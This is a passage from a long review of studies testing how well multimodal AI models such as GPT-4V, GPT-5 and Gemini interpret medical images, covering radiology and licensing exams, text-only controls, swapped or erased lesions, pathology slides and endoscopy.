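Researchers at Henry Ford Health in Detroit saw the same problem when they gave GPT-4V retired questions from the American College of Radiology's in-training examinations for radiology residents. *Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images* (2024), published by the Radiological Society of North America, reproduces one of the questions. The scan shows an obvious lesion in the left adrenal gland, which sits above the kidney. GPT-4V did not mention it, described a liver lesion that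 was not there, and then chose the correct answer.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly even if it misreads the scan. The text of the question may favour one option even without the scan. The list of options also limits the wrong answers that a misreading can lead to. Suppose that only one option is a cancer that has spread through the abdomen. A model that wrongly reports a liver lesion will pick that option just as readily as a model that detects the real lesion in the adrenal gland.

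Luck probably played a small part too. If GPT-4V had either known the answer to an NEJM quiz or guessed blindly among the five options, it would have made about 48 guesses to get 38 wrong, and about 10 of those guesses would have been right. The judges found flaws in the explanations for 60 right answers, so most of those answers must have come from partial information, such as clues in the text or a partly correct description.

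A hospital report has no answer options that could help correct a misreading. The adrenal answer counted as correct on the examination, but doctors acting on it would have checked a healthy liver and left a possibly cancerous lesion uninvestigated.

Buckley and colleagues repeated NEJM quizzes without their images, and a Japanese team did the same with the national medical licensing examination. The next section covers both tests.

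### Radiology examinations

The full College of Radiology set had 377 questions. GPT-4V got 159 of the 195 text-only questions right (81.5%), but only 87 of the 182 with an image (47.8%). The two groups contained different questions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to poor image reading. Still, the text score matched that of the earlier text-only GPT-4, according to Chad Klochko, the radiologist who led the research. GPT-4V evidently had a good deal of radiology knowledge but had trouble applying it to images. Its image scores ranged from 69% on chest questions to 2 out of 10 in nuclear medicine.

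The researchers also tried five wordings of the prompt. Asking GPT-4V to think step by step raised its score on text questions by 6 to 9 points compared with three of the other wordings. On image questions, they found no evidence of a difference between any two prompts. Longer reasoning can help a model combine facts it already has, but it can't add a finding the model missed in the image.

One short prompt led GPT-4V to decline 120 questions, most of them with images. RSNA reports its score under that prompt as 183 out of 265, or 69%. Counting every question it did not answer as wrong would give 183 out of 377, or 49%. (The 265 and the 120 add up to eight more questions than the set contains, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

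According to Radiology Business' *Popular LLMs confidently fail at answering image-based board questions*, a team at Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center got a similar result with 222 image questions from national radiology board examinations. GPT-4V scored 54% and its successor, GPT-4o, scored 59%, and neither passed. Both did significantly better when the question included clinical information.

### Licensing questions, with and without the image

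Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, tested GPT-4V in October 2023 on 227 multiple-choice questions with images. Of these, 51 came from sample papers for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 26 from a practice paper for the radiology board examination, and 150 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. The team also gave the examination questions, without their images, to the text-only GPT-4.

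| Questions with images | GPT-4V, with the image | GPT-4, without it |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE Step 1 (19) | 16 (84.2%) | 12 (63.2%) |
| USMLE Step 2 (14) | 12 (85.7%) | 9 (64.3%) |
| USMLE Step 3 (18) | 16 (88.9%) | 12 (66.7%) |
| Radiology board practice (26) | 19 (73.1%) | 7 (26.9%) |

GPT-4 answered 33 of the 51 licensing questions (65%) correctly without seeing any images. That is above the pass mark of about 60%, and it means most of GPT-4V's 86% on these questions is not evidence that it can read images. The radiology questions are better evidence, because GPT-4 scored 27% on them and GPT-4V scored 73%. However, the two models may differ in more than vision, and GPT-4V's 73% comes from 19 correct answers out of 26, which is compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 86%. The paper's published totals also contain an error, since they would give GPT-4V 29 correct answers to 28 text-only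 questions.

In one case, GPT-4V's answer depended on the X-ray. The patient's symptoms fitted both bacterial pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung, and more than 70% of students got the question wrong on their first attempt. GPT-4V pointed to a Hampton hump on the X-ray, a sign of lung tissue that has died because a clot cut off its blood supply, and answered correctly. When the team removed the X-ray, it changed its answer to pneumonia.

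### Hints and explanations

On the AMBOSS questions, GPT-4V scored 63%, which placed it between the 72nd and 80th percentile of students preparing for the three steps. AMBOSS supplies an expert's hint for each question, typically a short paragraph describing the image, and with these hints GPT-4V's accuracy rose to 86%. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4V wrote usable chest X-ray reports once it had the correct list of conditions. However, the hints are meant to steer students towards the answer, so they probably did more than describe the image.

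It is uncertain how much the hints helped. Yang, Yao and colleagues report that hints corrected 22 of the 55 wrong answers, but the accuracy figures in the same paper imply a net gain of 34.

A doctor with 35 years' experience, a nurse and a third-year medical student compared each of GPT-4V's explanations with the one written by AMBOSS's experts. They did not know which was which or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly.

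| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert | No preference | Preferred GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (95) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong (55) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 55 wrong answers, 42 involved a misreading of the image, 25 a reasoning error and 10 invented information.

Yang, Yao and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V explained its right answers almost as well as the experts did, while Jin and colleagues found flaws in over a third of such explanations. The studies' methods partly explain the difference. Assessors in the first study chose the explanation they preferred and searched for errors only where the final answer was wrong, so a fluent explanation with a small misreading could pass. Jin's judges checked every section against the official explanation, and each worked in the relevant specialty. Their study is therefore the better guide to how often GPT-4V misread an image and still answered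 correctly.

When GPT-4V answered wrongly, the assessors preferred the experts' explanations, but that is of little use to a doctor, who would have only GPT-4V's explanation to read. The team also tried an informal consultation, like one between doctors, using a published case of a 45-year-old woman with high blood pressure and confusion. GPT-4V's first reply about her CT scan was irrelevant, and it needed five more prompts to list possible diagnoses. It answered correctly about the next steps once the physician had named the suspected disease and pointed to the relevant area of the scan.

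### Whether GPT-4V had seen the questions before

A model's training data may include published quizzes and their answers. If NEJM posted its quizzes at a steady rate, about four in five of the 207 were online by April 2023, the knowledge cut-off of the version released to developers. Either a memorised answer or a strong clue in the text would produce the pattern Jin's judges found, a correct choice with a faulty description of the picture. Comparing GPT-4V's scores on quizzes from before and after the cut-off would help to distinguish memorisation from reliance on the text.

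AMBOSS offers a partial check on whether GPT-4V had seen the questions in training, because its questions sit behind a paywall and its terms forbid automated copying. GPT-4V scored 63% there, against 86% on the public USMLE samples. The team chose equal numbers of AMBOSS questions from five difficulty levels, although the hardest level makes up only 5% of the bank. Weighting the levels by their true share raises the score to about 66%, so the sampling explains little of the gap. The rest may mean that GPT-4V had seen the public questions, or that AMBOSS questions are harder. Yang, Yao and colleagues add that they can't guarantee OpenAI kept AMBOSS material out of its training data.

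### Radiology's Last Exam

Newer models have done better on examinations. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight newer models that a University of Tokyo team tested on Japan's radiology board examination, with large gains since the team's previous report in June 2024.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tests image reading without the answer options and patient histories that make such examinations easier. It has 50 difficult cases, each a single X-ray, CT or MRI image, and asks for one specific diagnosis per case. The team kept the cases private so that they could not enter training data.

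| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists (4) | 83% |
| Radiology trainees (4) | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The cases were deliberately hard, so these scores underestimate how the models would do on routine work. The scores also depend heavily on the format. Datta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on a radiology society's quiz cases, a result not significantly different from that of expert radiologists.

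More reasoning again brought almost no benefit. GPT-5 scored 25% at low effort and 26% at high effort, which took six times as long. Its written reasoning contained errors like those GPT-4V made two years earlier. In one case GPT-5 missed a swelling at the lower end of the ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder, and reported cysts in two normal kidneys. In another it described overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal.

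The gap narrowed quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), by the same team, reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the same cases through the web page and 57% through the API. It may not have overtaken the trainees, though. The first paper gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average 56%, not 45%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro had only matched the trainees.

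The second edition, in 2026, had 200 cases and compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Readers also rated their confidence and could answer "I don't know," which scored zero. A confident right answer earned full marks, and a confident wrong one lost the same number. The radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several models lost points by giving confident wrong diagnoses when they could have answered "I don't know."

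None of the 2023 quiz studies scored confidence in this way. An ordinary multiple-choice test rewards guessing, because a blank and a wrong answer both score zero.

### MAI-DxO and diagnosis from written findings

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely covered recent comparison with doctors. It tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the NEJM. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five physicians who debate which question to ask or test to order next. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system then asks for details, and another language model, which has the full case file, replies in words, so the comparison did not test image reading.

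MAI-DxO also receives scan results as text. In one case, it asked about earlier imaging for a 63-year-old woman who had become short of breath. The reply described soft-tissue thickening around both kidneys and the aorta, and fluid around the lungs. A radiologist had already read the scans, so MAI-DxO did not have to do the task GPT-4V failed most often. Nori and colleagues list using actual images as future work.

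The best configuration of MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent ones. The physicians were generalists, although hospitals would refer many such patients to specialists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines because the cases are online. MAI-DxO did about as well on the recent cases as on the full set. Most of the recent cases appeared after the underlying models' training had ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. Every case had a serious diagnosis, so the test could not measure false alarms.

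The version published in *Science* in October 2026 made the comparison fairer to the physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the NEJM cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the work was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients, though a hospital study is planned.

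Another *Science* study, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, included real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. In the article's example, the model worked from the patient's medical records and correctly suspected that lupus, an autoimmune disease, had inflamed the heart.

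## Experiments that changed what the model was given

A model can answer a medical image question correctly by using the image, the patient's history or the answer options, and a single score doesn't show which it used. Several teams investigated this by changing one part of the input at a time. They removed the image or the history, added worked examples to the prompt and, in tests of newer models, swapped scans between patients or erased the disease from the image.

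### The text-only control

A text-only control removes the images from the test. If a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly with or without them, it may know a lot of medicine, but the test provides no evidence that it can read a scan.

Comparing scores with and without the image can mislead in both directions. If the text already gives the answer, even an expert gains nothing from the image, so an unchanged score may only mean that the questions were a poor test of image reading. A drop in the score can exaggerate the role of the image, because some models refuse to answer without it and each refusal counts as an error.

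Total scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Adding an image may correct some answers and make others wrong, and these effects can cancel out.

### Journal quizzes with the picture or the text removed

The largest early test of this kind used the NEJM's Image Challenge quizzes. For *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases* (2023), Buckley, Diao and colleagues gave GPT-4V 934 of them through the chat page in October 2023. The first version of the paper, which appeared that November, reports that GPT-4V answered 61% correctly and that people who had taken the quizzes on the journal's website or app averaged 49%.

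Those respondents were probably doctors and trainees, but some may have guessed or answered more than once, so 49% is a weak human benchmark. The physicians whom Jin and colleagues recruited scored 77.8% from memory on 207 recent quizzes. GPT-4V scored 76% on the 41 quizzes from 2023 and 60% on the older ones, although its training had ended in 2022. Memorised answers would have raised its score on the older quizzes instead. The difference may be due to changes in the quiz format over the years. Several hundred quizzes ask only "What is the diagnosis?", while others describe the patient at length.

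Buckley's team ran every quiz three ways (text and image, text alone, and image alone) and sorted the quizzes into ten groups by the number of words in the question.

| Length of the question | GPT-4V's results |
|---|---|
| Shortest | Text and image together did no better than the image alone, and worse than the human respondents. Given text alone, the model often refused to answer. |
| Middle | Text and image together did better than either one alone. |
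| Longest | Text alone did as well as text and image together, and both did far better than the image alone and the human respondents. |

The human respondents did no better on quizzes with long captions than on those with short ones. GPT-4V outperformed them only on questions longer than those in the three shortest groups, so its lead depended on the text. One quiz asked about a rash under ultraviolet light. Without the picture, GPT-4V correctly answered erythrasma, a bacterial skin infection, reasoning that it was the diagnosis ultraviolet light can identify. When the answer depended on a visible shape, GPT-4V could miss something easy for people, such as a sunken breastbone that 79% of respondents recognised.

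The same team also tested GPT-4V on 69 clinicopathological conferences, long accounts of difficult cases at Massachusetts General Hospital that end in a confirmed diagnosis. GPT-4V received each case presentation up to the expert's discussion, with or without the images, and listed possible diagnoses.

| Result on 69 hospital cases | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 21 (30%) | 22 (32%) |
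| Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list | 40 (58%) | 55 (80%) |
| Average quality of the list, out of 5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The images made no difference to GPT-4V's first-choice diagnosis and made the rest of its list worse. The model tended to offer broad categories such as "inflammatory conditions" when given images, but named specific diseases without them. Buckley and colleagues suggested that the images repeated what the text summarised and diluted its important details. A single physician graded all the answers, which is a bigger concern for the quality score than for whether the diagnosis was on the list.

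A model that relies on the written history is also vulnerable to errors in it. Buckley's team added a misleading patient history to such case challenges in work published in 2026, and one model's accuracy fell steeply, according to *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026).

### A licensing examination with and without its images

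Two Japanese teams tested GPT-4V on the same national medical licensing examination, held in February 2023, and only one used a text-only control.

In *The Performance of ChatGPT-4V in Interpreting Images and Tables*, Takagi, Koda and Watari (2024) found that GPT-4V scored 84.5% on text-only questions, about the same as human candidates. It scored 71.9% on 114 questions with images, against 85.0% for the candidates, and 35% on 20 questions with tables or figures. It passed the examination overall. Taken alone, the 71.9% suggests that the model reads medical images reasonably well, though not as well as a new doctor.

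In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, Nakao, Miki and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 108 of the image questions twice, once with the images and once without, each time in a new chat. It got 73 right with the images (68%) and 78 right without them (72%).

| | Right with the image | Wrong with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the image | 66 | 12 |
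| Wrong without the image | 7 | 23 |

The images changed the result on 19 questions, helping on 7 and hurting on 12. If helping and hurting were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 36% of the time. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that images made GPT-4V worse, but any benefit was probably small, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 3.

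A doctor on the team reviewed the seven gains and found that GPT-4V had interpreted the image correctly and relied on it in only two. The other five may have been due to chance, since ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts and the team asked each question once per condition. The doctor attributed 4 of the 12 losses to a wrong or insufficient reading of the image.

The examination was a poor test of image reading because GPT-4V could answer most of the questions from the text alone. It scored 78% without the images on the 98 questions that described a patient. The other ten were short questions that depended more on the picture, and it got three right with the images and two without. Those scores are close to what guessing would give, but ten questions are too few to support a firmer conclusion. Nakao's team also gave the model only the questions, in Japanese, and a better prompt might have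 improved its scores.

### Radiology cases where the images helped

Busch, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Text and Image Analysis*, reached the opposite result in November 2023. They took 207 cases with 1,312 images from a members-only collection of the Radiological Society of North America, so the cases were probably not in the model's training data. Text-only GPT-4 received the patient's history, while GPT-4V received the history and the images. The team asked each question three times and counted it as correct if the right answer appeared at least twice.

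| Task | GPT-4, history only | GPT-4V, history and images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis | 18% | 27% |
| Correct diagnosis among three | 28% | 35% |
| Multiple-choice question | 47% | 64% |

The questions explain part of the difference from the Japanese result. GPT-4V answered 72% of the licensing examination questions correctly from the text alone, so the images could add little. In the radiology cases, it reached the right diagnosis from the text alone less than one time in five. This fits the NEJM quizzes, where images helped when the text gave some information but not enough to determine the answer.

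The radiology cases also came with an average of six images each, which experts had chosen to show the disease. Like the results from key slices in the case studies, this result may not carry over to a full scan.

The study's design may also account for some of the gain. GPT-4V and GPT-4 are different models, and the team gave only GPT-4V a prompt that led it through the diagnosis step by step. In the Detroit study, step-by-step prompts had raised GPT-4V's score by several points, though only on text questions. The prompt's effect here is therefore uncertain, but it could explain a good part of the 9-point gain in first diagnoses. It is less likely to explain all of the 17-point gain on the multiple-choice questions. Running GPT-4V with the same prompt but no images would have shown how much the images contributed. Nakao's comparison is cleaner because it changed only the image.

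The two studies suggest that GPT-4V could extract some information from well-chosen images, but that this mattered only when the text gave little information. Even then, its first diagnosis was wrong in 73% of the radiology cases. Busch and colleagues also found that GPT-4V often ignored the case description when later messages added images, so they had to repeat the text. This might have contributed to the worse lists of diagnoses in the Massachusetts cases.

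### The same hospital images with and without a history

*Revolution or risk?* (2024) tested the effect of clinical context at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Four radiologists chose 206 studies with unequivocal findings and saved the image from each that best showed the finding. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they uploaded each image to ChatGPT in two separate chats. They asked only for the most likely diagnosis in the first, while in the second they also gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and later asked for other plausible diagnoses.

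| Image type | Image only | With context, first diagnosis | With context, any listed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray (60) | 16.7% | 25.0% | 61.7% |
| CT (60) | 3.3% | 28.3% | 60.0% |
| MRI (60) | 3.3% | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| Angiography (26) | 11.5% | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| All (206) | 8.3% | 29.1% | 63.6% |

Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of context. The third column also reflects extra chances to be right, because the team didn't ask for alternatives when it gave the image alone. The 63.6% therefore shouldn't be compared with the 8.3%, though a list that includes the correct disease can still be useful to a doctor.

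The rise from 8.3% to 29.1% could mean that the history helped GPT-4V interpret the image, as it helps a radiologist, or that GPT-4V guessed from the history. To find out, the team took the 47 cases that GPT-4V had got wrong without context and right with it. The radiologists uploaded a normal image of the same kind with the same history for each case. GPT-4V recognised the normal image as normal in only 4 of the 47 cases, so the history seems to have determined the answer in most of them. A patient with sudden breathlessness and a clear scan could therefore be diagnosed with a blood clot in the lung.

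Adding context also changed GPT-4V's diagnosis from correct to incorrect in five cases. In one, it identified a dislocated shoulder from the X-ray alone but diagnosed a pinched tendon when told that the patient was 58 and had shoulder pain.

The radiologists counted 258 invented findings in the 412 answers. Most were things that the image could have shown but didn't, such as an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Thirty-three were impossible for the image, such as a wrist fracture on a chest X-ray. Adding context to the prompt reduced the invented findings from 142 to 116, and cut the cases where GPT-4V mistook the body part or the type of scan from 56 to 9. The drop in those mistakes is unsurprising, because the prompt with context named the type of scan and the complaint often pointed to the body part.

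GPT-4V's explanations matched its diagnoses in 92.7% of cases, but only 39% of the findings it described were visible in the images. Its stated confidence was also unreliable. On a scale of 0 to 10, it almost always rated its certainty between 4 and 8, and even at 8 it was right less than half the time.

The team repeated 20 of the readings with context after 30 and 90 days. The paper reports accuracy of 95% on the first repeat and 70% on the second. These figures probably measure agreement with the original result, since GPT-4V had diagnosed only 29.1% of the whole set correctly at first. The radiologists also rated how closely the answers matched the originals on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rating fell from 4.1 to 3.3. Twenty images are a small sample, but a hospital that had tested GPT-4V in October couldn't have assumed it would behave the same way in January.

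GPT-4V at first refused to diagnose 89 of the 206 images when given no context and 27 when given context. The radiologists insisted until it gave a diagnosis, which may have lowered its score for images alone. In a hospital, refusing would have been the safest answer in some of those cases.

### Worked examples on cancer slides

Most of the tests so far were zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. Language models often do better when a prompt includes a few, so these tests may have understated what GPT-4V could do.

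Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, tested GPT-4V on small patches of stained tissue in November and December 2023. The model had to choose from fixed labels in three tasks: telling two kinds of colon polyp apart, detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, and sorting bowel tissue into eight types. The team put up to ten labelled examples of each category in the prompt, using a specialist pathology model called Phikon to pick the ones most similar to each test image.

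To make the comparison fair, the team trained four small image-recognition networks on the same examples, starting over for each test image and each number of examples. This took 3,600 training runs.

| Task | GPT-4V, no examples | GPT-4V, with examples | Best network, same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of polyp (60 images) | 56.7% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes (60 images) | 60.0% | 88.3% | 81.7% |
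| Eight types of bowel tissue (120 images) | 32.5% | 77.5% | 96.7% |

The first two rows use ten examples per type and the third uses five. Without examples, GPT-4V was close to guessing on the two-way tasks. It labelled all 30 cancerous lymph node images correctly but also reported cancer in 24 of the 30 healthy ones. With ten examples of each type, it reported cancer in 6 of the healthy images and still found 29 of the 30 cancers. The examples therefore helped it tell the two groups apart, rather than only making it report cancer less often.

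The claim that GPT-4V matched specialist networks needs qualification. It led by only two images out of 60 on the polyps and by four on the lymph nodes. Networks trained on 20 images are also weaker than those a laboratory would use. Ferber's team cites a pathology model, trained on a much larger collection, that scored 92.7% on the lymph node dataset and 82.7% on the polyps. The polyp score is just below GPT-4V's, but Ferber's team had kept only the polyp images on which all seven pathologists agreed, and those are probably easier. On the eight-way task, GPT-4V scored below three of the four networks.

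The result is harder to interpret because Phikon selected the examples by their similarity to the test image, and the comparison did not include Phikon as a classifier on its own. A laboratory with Phikon and a library of labelled images could classify new images by their closest matches, without GPT-4V. Randomly chosen examples also improved GPT-4V's accuracy, but by less.

### Whether zero-shot tests understated GPT-4V

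Zero-shot tests clearly understated GPT-4V's ability to sort tissue patches into a few named types. Adding examples to the prompt, with nothing else changed, raised its accuracy from near chance to more than 80%.

The evidence on chest X-rays is much less favourable. In Jiang and colleagues' test, worked examples improved only the style of the reports. Zhou and colleagues measured a gain, but it may have come from GPT-4V copying codes from the examples. Liu and colleagues had also seen GPT-4V copy the overall conclusion of its examples.

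The tasks plausibly explain the difference. A tissue patch shows a single texture, so a similar patch with a label nearly gives the answer. A chest X-ray report covers dozens of structures, and an example from another patient shows how to write about them but not what is wrong with the patient being tested. The tissue test also deliberately used worked examples that were similar to the test image. A zero-shot score is therefore best read as a measure of how the model performed when a doctor or patient asked ChatGPT an ordinary question, which is how most people would have used it in 2023. It does not set an upper limit on what a laboratory could have built with the same model.

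### Newer models without their images

Researchers have since run the text-only control on the models that replaced GPT-4V. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, removed the images from quizzes published by the NEJM and the medical journal *JAMA*. Clinicians also helped select 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian examination for doctors with a blank picture. All the questions in the table were multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 20%.

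| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM (743) | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| *JAMA* (1,141) | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| NEJM, image required (175) | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |
| Italian examination (60) | GPT-5 mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
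| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-5 scored higher on the NEJM quizzes without images than GPT-4o did with them. Images still improved scores, especially on the 175 questions, where GPT-5 gained 29 points. The models therefore used the images, but the benchmark scores overstate how well they did so.

GPT-4o's large drops in score show how refusals make these results hard to interpret. Felizzi's team interpreted the model's 28-point drop as the strongest evidence of reliance on the image, but also reported that it lost the marks largely by declining to answer. Its 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions, far below what guessing would score, has the same cause. A model that declines when the scan is missing is safer than one that guesses, but the drop is little evidence of how well either would read the scan.

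Without the image, GPT-5 still scored 37.7% on questions that require it. Gu's team found that this score depended partly on the wrong options. When they replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, the score fell to 20%, the level of guessing. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, as would be expected if the image ruled out the irrelevant options. Memorised question-and-answer pairs, or patterns in which options tend to appear together, would explain GPT-5's score without the image. The prompt also told the models to reply only with an option, which encourages guessing.

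*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested GPT-5.1 on questions whose images were missing. The model scored lower in most categories of question when the prompt said there was no image and asked for a best guess than when the prompt was unchanged. A control that tells the model to guess can therefore understate how much of a benchmark the model can answer from the text alone.

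With the prompt unchanged but no image supplied, models described details of the missing image in more than 60% of cases on average. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to interpret missing ECGs and skin photographs, its frequent answers included heart attack and melanoma. A patient whose upload failed without warning could get such a diagnosis for a picture the model never received.

Asadi's team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it never saw the X-rays, the questions must contain clues to their answers.

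The team proposed removing every question that any of the tested models could answer without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, this left 514, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. This method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, so the remaining ones are harder than average and the lower score is not a corrected estimate of the model's ability. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing.

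### Swapped scans and erased lesions

Removing the image is a crude change, because a model may detect that there is no X-ray and still fail to use the part of an X-ray that matters. Later tests therefore gave the model a real image that changed the correct answer.

Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they took as a sign of brittle reliance on learned associations. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored near zero. GPT-5 chose the answer that fitted the new picture about half the time, so it was making some use of the images, and the replacement pictures may simply have been harder to read.

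*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* applied the same idea to 2,548 yes-or-no questions on chest X-rays, using openly available models. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Three others used the image, but they changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the researchers substituted an X-ray with the opposite answer. They also changed 22% to 26% when the new X-ray had the same answer. When shown a photograph of a cat, one of these three usually replied that there was no chest in the picture, so it could recognize an obviously wrong image and still miss a change in the finding.

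A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the models that received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on one part of the test, where every finding asked about was present, because it nearly always answered yes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

In November 2026, Gurram's team published the most precise test so far, covering nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They took 219 images that showed a marked lesion, such as a brain tumour, and used software to replace the lesion with plausible normal tissue. As a control, they made the same edit elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. A model that uses the image should stop reporting the lesion in the first version and keep reporting it in the second.

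The nine models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still contained the lesion, but they also reported it on 41% to 62% of the images that no longer did. When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with a plain grey square, no model reported a lesion, and all of them asked for a better image. The models had an explicit option to make that request, which earlier tests had not always offered. Current models can therefore pass the grey-square test and still base their answers on a lesion's surroundings instead of the lesion itself. Worked examples, a warning to be cautious and the highest reasoning setting did not remove the problem in the three models that the researchers tested further.

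Some of these apparent errors were correct readings. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which ones had been edited, and they still found the lesion in 16. On the 20 they judged free of it, the nine models still reported it 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The sample was small, and more radiologists were still reading the images.

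Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images. It still reported only 9.6% of the lesions that had been erased, and it was correct on 85% of the images with lesions. On pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames from the same patients, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than before this training.

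## Endoscopy, where demonstrations and benchmark scores disagree

Early tests of GPT-4V on endoscopy images reached opposite conclusions. A paper that printed six cases found the model promising, while a test on 1,587 images found that it chose the right label for about one in five. One might expect a model that learned from internet pictures to read endoscopy images well, because they are colour frames from a camera inside the body and look more like ordinary photographs than X-rays or CT slices do.

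### What a model could do with an endoscopy picture

*EndoBench* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four procedures. In gastroscopy a camera goes down the throat to the stomach, in colonoscopy it goes into the large bowel, and in capsule endoscopy the patient swallows a tiny camera. In surgical endoscopy a surgeon watches a keyhole operation through the camera.

A doctor could ask a model to find a polyp (a growth on the lining of the bowel) in a colonoscopy frame, outline it, name its type or write the report. The type affects treatment. Doctors remove adenomas because most bowel cancers develop from them, but they may only need to watch a hyperplastic polyp, according to *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification*. Doctors usually confirm the type by removing the polyp and sending it to a laboratory.

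A polyp's size also affects its treatment, but a single frame has no scale, because the same polyp looks larger when the camera is closer. In a case from *Potential of Multimodal Large Language Models for Data Mining of Medical Images* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo still estimated that a polyp was 1 to 2 cm across. Its output also described the polyp as looking typical of harmless types but possibly being an adenoma, which is consistent with almost any laboratory result.

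### Six cases in a survey of 16 kinds of image

In December 2023, Liu, Jiang and colleagues, a group led from the University of Georgia, published the favourable paper, *Holistic Evaluation of GPT-4V for Biomedical Imaging*. It covers 16 categories, from chest and dental X-rays to images of gene activity in the brain. Like the Shanghai team's earlier survey, it consists of individual marked cases. Of the 131 cases it prints, 30 are chest X-rays and six are endoscopy pictures from four public collections.

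| Collection | Contents | Task for GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG | 1,000 pictures of polyps, with outlines | Locate the polyp, write a report |
| CVC-ClinicDB | 612 frames from colonoscopy videos | Diagnose and locate polyps |
| CholecSeg8k | 8,080 pictures of gallbladder surgery, in 13 classes | Sort into classes |
| m2caiSeg | Pictures taken during surgery | Sort into classes |

The team marked statements as correct, wrong or uncertain, as the Shanghai team had, and gave no accuracy figure for endoscopy. For the first polyp, the reference answer was a picture with the polyp outlined, which can confirm the polyp's location but not most of what a written report says about it.

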